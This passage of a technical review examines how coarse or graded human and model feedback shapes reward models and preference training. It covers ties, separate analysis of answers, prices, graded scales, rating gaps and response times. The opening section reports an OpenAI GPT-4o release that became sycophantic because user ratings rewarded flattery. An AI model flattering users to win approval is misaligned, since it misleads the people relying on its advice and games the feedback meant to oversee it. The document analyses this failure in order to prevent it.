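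OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Its user trials normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in such a trial too, so the trial can't reveal the bias.

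Coarseness may have made the problem worse. A thumbs-up for a pleasant compliment counts as much as a thumbs-up for advice that saved someone from a serious mistake, and compliments are much easier to produce. Users may also fail to notice an error in a flattering answer, in which case the model isn't penalized for it.

However, the case doesn't show that more detailed feedback would have prevented the problem. The same users might have given flattering answers 9 out of 10. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and said only that user feedback likely played a role. A few days earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change what users judge and when, without making their ratings more detailed. To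 isolate the effect of coarseness, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and one on numerical ratings from the same users.

### Ties and abstentions

Letting the overseer call ties can stop a worse answer from beating a better one, but the feedback may still favour flattery. Suppose an overseer overrates flattering answers by 0.2 and calls a tie whenever two answers seem to differ by 0.2 or less. A flattering answer then beats a plain one only if it is actually better, by any amount, while a plain answer has to be more than 0.4 better to win.

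Ties carry information about the size of a difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, where the median tie rate was 21% for closely matched models and ties became rarer as the margin grew. Discarding ties makes differences look larger than they are. If A wins 40 votes, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, A's share is 67% without the ties but 60% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training their reward model because the standard penalty for pairs does not account for them.

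Some judges overuse ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages by relevance to a search. They were right at least 85% of the time when they picked a winner, but they often called a tie when one passage was clearly more relevant. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the art experts who called more ties agreed less with the group, but there were only five of them, too few to establish a pattern.

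Zhao, Wang and Chen found that telling judges to ignore citations can reduce bias but produce too many ties. Under the strictest of their instructions, worse answers with citations never won. But when one answer lacked a necessary step, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so 11% to 15% of the time. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The researchers regard that version as a stress test, but a milder one that put correctness first still lowered Claude's rate to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79%. The judges remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem.

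Another approach is to have the judge compare two answers in both orders and ignore inconsistent verdicts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this with a model as the judge. If the two verdicts differ, the method picks a winner at random, which gives each answer half a vote on average. This removes a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for assertive answers, which stays the same in both orders. Tripathi and colleagues also combined the results of both orders, and their judges still reversed a third of their comparisons.

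### Judging each answer alone first

The judges in Jeong and colleagues' study often identified a flaw and then ignored it, so the researchers separated analysis from comparison. In their method, PREPAIR, the judge first analyses each answer separately, then compares the answers using both analyses. On the tricky pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%, about the same as with scores. GPT-4o's accuracy, which was already high, hardly changed.

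The benefit seems to come from hiding the other answer. When the models wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers visible, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 38% and GPT-4o mini 69%. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR kept some of the advantage of comparing: GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, still above the 62% it achieved with scores. The method requires an extra analysis for each answer, but the judge can reuse it in other comparisons involving that answer.

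In Zhao, Wang and Chen's method, a model first rewrites each answer as a standard record that leaves out the citations, keeps the conclusion and reasoning, and lists any missing support. A judge then compares the records. Five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a missing step, and never picked the worse one because of its citations. The method cost between five and six times as much as a single comparison. Because the record lists missing support, the first step does part of the judging, and the results don't show how much the comparison adds.

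The designer has to know which feature to remove and be able to separate it from quality. Citations are fairly easy to strip out. Flattery is harder to remove if it consists of agreeing with a user's mistaken plan, because removing it would change the substance of the answer. Analysing each answer separately won't help either if the overseer also believes the plan is good.

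## Does it help to ask how strong a preference is?

An overseer who prefers one answer to another usually has some idea how much better it is, but a comparison doesn't record this. Designers can ask the overseer how strong the preference is or estimate it from observable behavior, such as how quickly the overseer chose. Either method gives the learner an extra number, which has errors of its own.

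### Putting a price on an answer

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons on single prompts can't settle trade-offs between prompts, measured the strength of preferences in money. They hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a data set by the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, the labeller marked the better answer and entered the most they would happily pay, hypothetically, to get it instead of the worse one. For some pairs, labellers valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They said naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

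The researchers divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, so someone whose prices are all ten times too high ends up with the same numbers as if they had been accurate. This doesn't correct for a labeller who exaggerates only some improvements, and it assumes that everyone's pairs have similar stakes on average.

If $p$ is the price, the penalty for a pair is

$$(r_w - r_l - p)^2.$$

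This penalty is lowest when the gap between the two rewards equals the price, whereas the standard penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. A price near zero therefore trains the two rewards to be almost equal. As in DPO, the developer can replace the rewards with the language model's own probabilities and train the model directly.

In the experiment with models that differed on only three prompts, the price-based and choice-based formulas disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. The labeller liked the price formula's pick at least as much as the other model in 44 of them, and the choice formula's pick in 16. These add up to 60, presumably because the labeller was indifferent in 12 cases, which count for both formulas. Leaving those out, the labeller preferred the price formula's pick in 32 cases and the choice formula's in 4.

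The second experiment used a reward model as the overseer. One learner received the exact reward gap for every pair, and the other received only its sign. The learner with gaps improved its average reward by 50% more, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the sign-only learner did after 14,000. But the gaps had no errors, whereas real prices would contain some. The signs were also free of errors, so the sign-only learner couldn't use inconsistencies in them to infer the size of a gap.

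The third experiment used the prices people gave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the better answer was better in substance or style.

| | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
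| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices reduced accuracy on style and improved it some on substance, which is the purpose of using prices. But both models ranked the pairs little better than chance, and the researchers gave no margins of error. The results also depended heavily on the penalty weight β. With a β of 0.01, the model trained on prices scored 65% on the first measure, compared with 50% for the other model. With a β of 0.25, both scored 34%.

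The labels were noisy. On a small set of pairs that several labellers judged, agreement was about 67%, and each pair in the training data had a price from only one person. The prices still contained information that choices didn't, because a model trained on prices predicted the prices of new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

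Asking annotators for a grade is a simpler way to measure how strong a preference is. In the public data sets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators grade each pair from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The designer then has to decide how much each grade should count. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to do this, all of which use numbers the designer picks by hand.

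| Grade | Margin | Weight | Probability | Gap implied by the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 65% | 0.6 |

The first solution subtracts a margin from the gap before computing the usual penalty, so the preferred answer needs a larger lead to get the same low penalty. The second multiplies the penalty by a weight, which has the same effect as repeating the pair. The third treats the grade as the share of people who would prefer the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each share corresponds to a specific gap, so choosing the shares also sets the gaps.

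Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the values of the grades from the data. They assume that an annotator perceives the gap with some random noise and reports whichever grade covers the perceived value. Cut points on the number line separate the grades. If $s$ is the true gap, the chance of a grade that lies between two cut points is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s).$$

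Suppose the positive cut points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. An answer whose reward is 2 higher than the other's would be graded "significantly better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. In the other 18%, the annotator would call a tie or prefer the other answer. Training adjusts the rewards and the cut points together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

If annotators call almost every improvement significant, the highest cut point moves closer to zero and the exaggeration does little harm. But all annotators share the same cut points, so the method can't correct for differences in how enthusiastic they are. The method also needs a penalty on large cut points. Once every gap falls between the right cut points, doubling all the rewards and cut points improves the fit, so without the penalty they would keep growing.

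The researchers trained three language models on each of the two data sets and measured how often the resulting reward models picked the better answer on two standard tests. Averaging their six results for each test gives these figures:

| | Learned cut points | Margins | Weights | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.5% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| RM-Bench | 63.8% | 62.8% | 62.0% | 59.9% |

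Learned cut points had the highest average on both tests, but they beat all three other methods in only 7 of the 12 individual results. Trying every hand-set method and keeping the best would have worked about as well.

All four methods use grades, so the table doesn't show how much grades add to plain comparisons. The researchers tested this in only one configuration, where a standard Bradley–Terry reward model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the model with learned cut points made 282. They also report that the wrong answer's average lead in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. This drop is less informative than the error counts because the two models' rewards are on different scales, and the penalty on cut points keeps the second model's rewards small.

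The method tolerated inaccurate grades well. Moving every grade by one level left the RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones also did little harm, though performance declined as more were replaced.

### Rating gaps

Sometimes an overseer has already scored each answer separately, and the difference between the two scores gives another estimate of the gap. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add this rating gap to DPO. If $g$ is the rating gap and Δ is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, the penalty in their method RDPO is

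$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right).$$

This is again a margin, but its size depends on each pair's ratings. The designer chooses $\beta_1$, which should be larger when the ratings are less trustworthy. With a β of 0.1, a rating gap of 2 creates a margin of 2 if $\beta_1$ is 0.1 and 8 if $\beta_1$ is 0.025.

Ratings should help most when gaps are large, since comparisons then give little information about their size. The clearest example is a second method, ML-RDPO, which adds a squared penalty like the one for prices to the ordinary DPO penalty. If rewards range up to $R$ and the rating gaps have random errors with variance $V$, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the smaller of $R^2e^R$ and $R^2 + V$. For $R = 5$ and $V = 1$, these are about 3,700 and 26. The guarantee assumes that the rating errors average to zero, so it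 doesn't cover an overseer who consistently overrates flattery.

RDPO's error is guaranteed to be at most of the same order as DPO's, whatever kind of errors the ratings contain, and smaller if the ratings are good. But the designer has to set $\beta_1$ according to the average squared error of the rating gaps, which they normally wouldn't know.

Viano and colleagues tested the effect of wrong ratings by swapping the scores of the two answers in 10% or 30% of the pairs rated by GPT-4. Performance fell quickly as swaps increased when $\beta_1$ was 1/40, which places a lot of trust in the ratings, but hardly changed when $\beta_1$ was 1/10. Random noise in the ratings had a similar effect.

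With the original ratings, RDPO came first in three of six tests and second or third in the others. Methods that used only comparisons or only ratings did worse in all six. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings, and it still beat DPO when half the pairs were unrated. However, the tests measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the trained model's answers over GPT-4's. If GPT-4 and Claude share a bias, such as one toward long answers, training on GPT-4's ratings would improve these results without making the answers better.

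### Agreement and response time

Some data sets already contain clues about the strength of a preference, such as how many annotators agreed or how long each took. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these clues only to rank comparisons by strength, because they are hard to convert into amounts. It also ranks comparisons together only when the clue means the same thing for all of them. With response times, it ranks each annotator's choices separately, since a quick decision for one person may be a slow one for another.

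Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the preferred answers lead by $s_1$ and $s_2$, the learner tries to maximize

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

The first fraction is the chance that the faster choice is the strongest, and the second is the chance that the slower choice is stronger than no preference, which has a gap of zero. If the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the value is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same likelihood. For a choice without a usable clue, only the second fraction applies. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner can combine choices with and without clues.

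Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. They repeated the experiment 100 times, with up to 50 training comparisons in each run. The table shows how often the learner predicted new choices correctly after training on all 50.

| Simulated choices and times | Choices only | Times ranked within annotators | Times ranked across annotators | Times shuffled |
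|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Separate errors in choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Both from one decision process | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

Response times helped when the learner compared times from the same annotator. When it ranked all annotators' times together, it treated differences in how quickly people answered as differences in how strong their preferences were, and it did worse than it would have with choices alone.

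They then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of chatbot answers. Ranking pairs by how much the four agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times worked poorly, possibly because the annotators were also answering other questions during the time measured.

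Agreement between annotators is a free measure of preference strength only if the developer has already paid several people to judge each pair. It also measures something slightly different from strength, because people can all agree about a trivial improvement, and if they have strong but opposite preferences, their disagreement will look like a weak preference.

### How decision times reveal gaps

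Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate amounts. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. In this model, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of the evidence. It starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but on average it moves towards the option they prefer at a speed $v$, which equals the gap. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold $b$, and B when it reaches $-b$. The chance of choosing A and the average decision time are then

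$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

When $b$ is ½, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1. In the chatbot example, 60% of users prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 8. Both groups nearly always pick their favourite, but the majority takes 2.4 times as long to decide on average (0.151 versus 0.062 in the model's units).

The estimator counts each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then multiplies that number by a weight that depends on the response time $t$. For quick answers the weight is close to $b/t - 1/b$. In the example, an answer after 0.06 units gets a weight of about 6.3, and one after 0.15 units gets about 1.4. Echenique and colleagues prove that with the exact weights, among people with the same gap, the weighted answers average out to that gap. Even if each person answers anonymously and only once,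 the average over the whole population therefore approaches the average gap, here 1.4 in favour of B, which can't be estimated from choices alone.

The learner also has to estimate the threshold $b$. It can do so from the fastest answers, because a higher threshold delays even people with strong preferences.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so slow answers from more cautious people will look like weak preferences. The basic model also leaves out reading time, which for two long chatbot answers could be far longer than the time spent deciding. The paper proposes adjustments for both problems.

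The researchers tested the estimator on choices that 98 people had made between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, to estimate the group's average trade-off between money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate based on response times was within about 4° of the right direction, compared with 6° or 7° for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices alone. The improvement was small, and the problem was easy because there were only two weights to learn. These choices also required far less reading than a pair of chatbot answers.

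### When grades make a ranking worse

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. In each group, 80% say their choice is slightly better, which counts as 1 point, and 20% say it is much better, which counts as 4. After 100 answers, a majority vote picks A about 98% of the time, while adding up the points picks A about 95% of the time. Adding up points would need nearly 60% more answers to be as reliable as the majority vote.

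Grades do worse here because their size doesn't depend on the true gap. People would use "much better" equally often for a tiny improvement and an enormous one, so the extra points only add noise. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that this happens whenever grade size doesn't depend on the gap, there are no ties, and the learner ranks options by adding up their points. With enough answers, keeping only the direction of each one makes a wrong order far less likely. The example's pattern of mostly mild grades and a few extreme ones is the worst possible on a scale that runs up to 4.

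Despite this result, graded answers contain at least as much information as plain choices, because a learner can always turn grades into choices. If it worked out that the sizes were meaningless, it could ignore them and do as well as it would with choices alone. The error comes from treating the points as accurate measures of preference strength. Ordinal regression avoids some of this risk by learning what the grades mean, but it still assumes that people use higher grades more often when the gap is larger.

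Xu and colleagues also tested their idea on film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the users' rating differences to decide which film was better, then checked the result against the other 30%. Counting how many users preferred each film gave more accurate predictions than adding up the rating differences. However, they judged the predictions by which film the remaining users preferred, which is what a majority vote estimates. If a minority feels more strongly than the majority, adding up the differences may correctly identify the film with the higher average rating and still fail this test.

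### When a rough measure is enough

The more the stakes vary, the less accurate the amounts have to be. Take the change to a language model that makes one answer 10 points better and two others 1 point worse each. Suppose the overseer's amounts can be wrong by a factor of $k$ in either direction. In the worst case, the reported gain is $10/k$ and the reported loss is $2k$, so the learner still accepts the change if $k$ is below $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2. If the gain were 100 points, the amounts could be wrong by a factor of 7 without reversing the decision. If it were 2.5 points, an error of 12% could reverse it.

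A rough measure of preference strength is most useful when a few cases matter far more than the rest. If all cases matter about equally, counting wins gives nearly the right answer, and adding noisy measurements of strength can make it worse.

Asking for a price also takes time. If it makes each comparison take 10% longer, labellers could instead make about 10% more comparisons, which would reduce random error by about 5%. The extra comparisons may be the better use of the time when each one already covers the whole objective. But when labellers compare answers to single prompts, extra comparisons won't show which prompts matter most, so even a crude price is probably worth the time. The developer can also ask for prices on only some pairs, since ML-RDPO and ResponseRank both accept data with some strengths missing.

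It is riskier to ask how strong a preference is when overseers have a stake in the result. They can inflate the prices of only the options they want to win, and dividing prices by their standard deviation doesn't prevent this.

A developer can check whether a measure of strength is informative by shuffling the strengths among the pairs, training again, and seeing whether performance drops. Beating the standard method, which uses only plain comparisons, is not enough to show that the strengths are useful. On MultiPref's own test questions, ResponseRank beat it even with random strengths, perhaps because its formula reduces overfitting. Random strengths gave no advantage on RewardBench 2.
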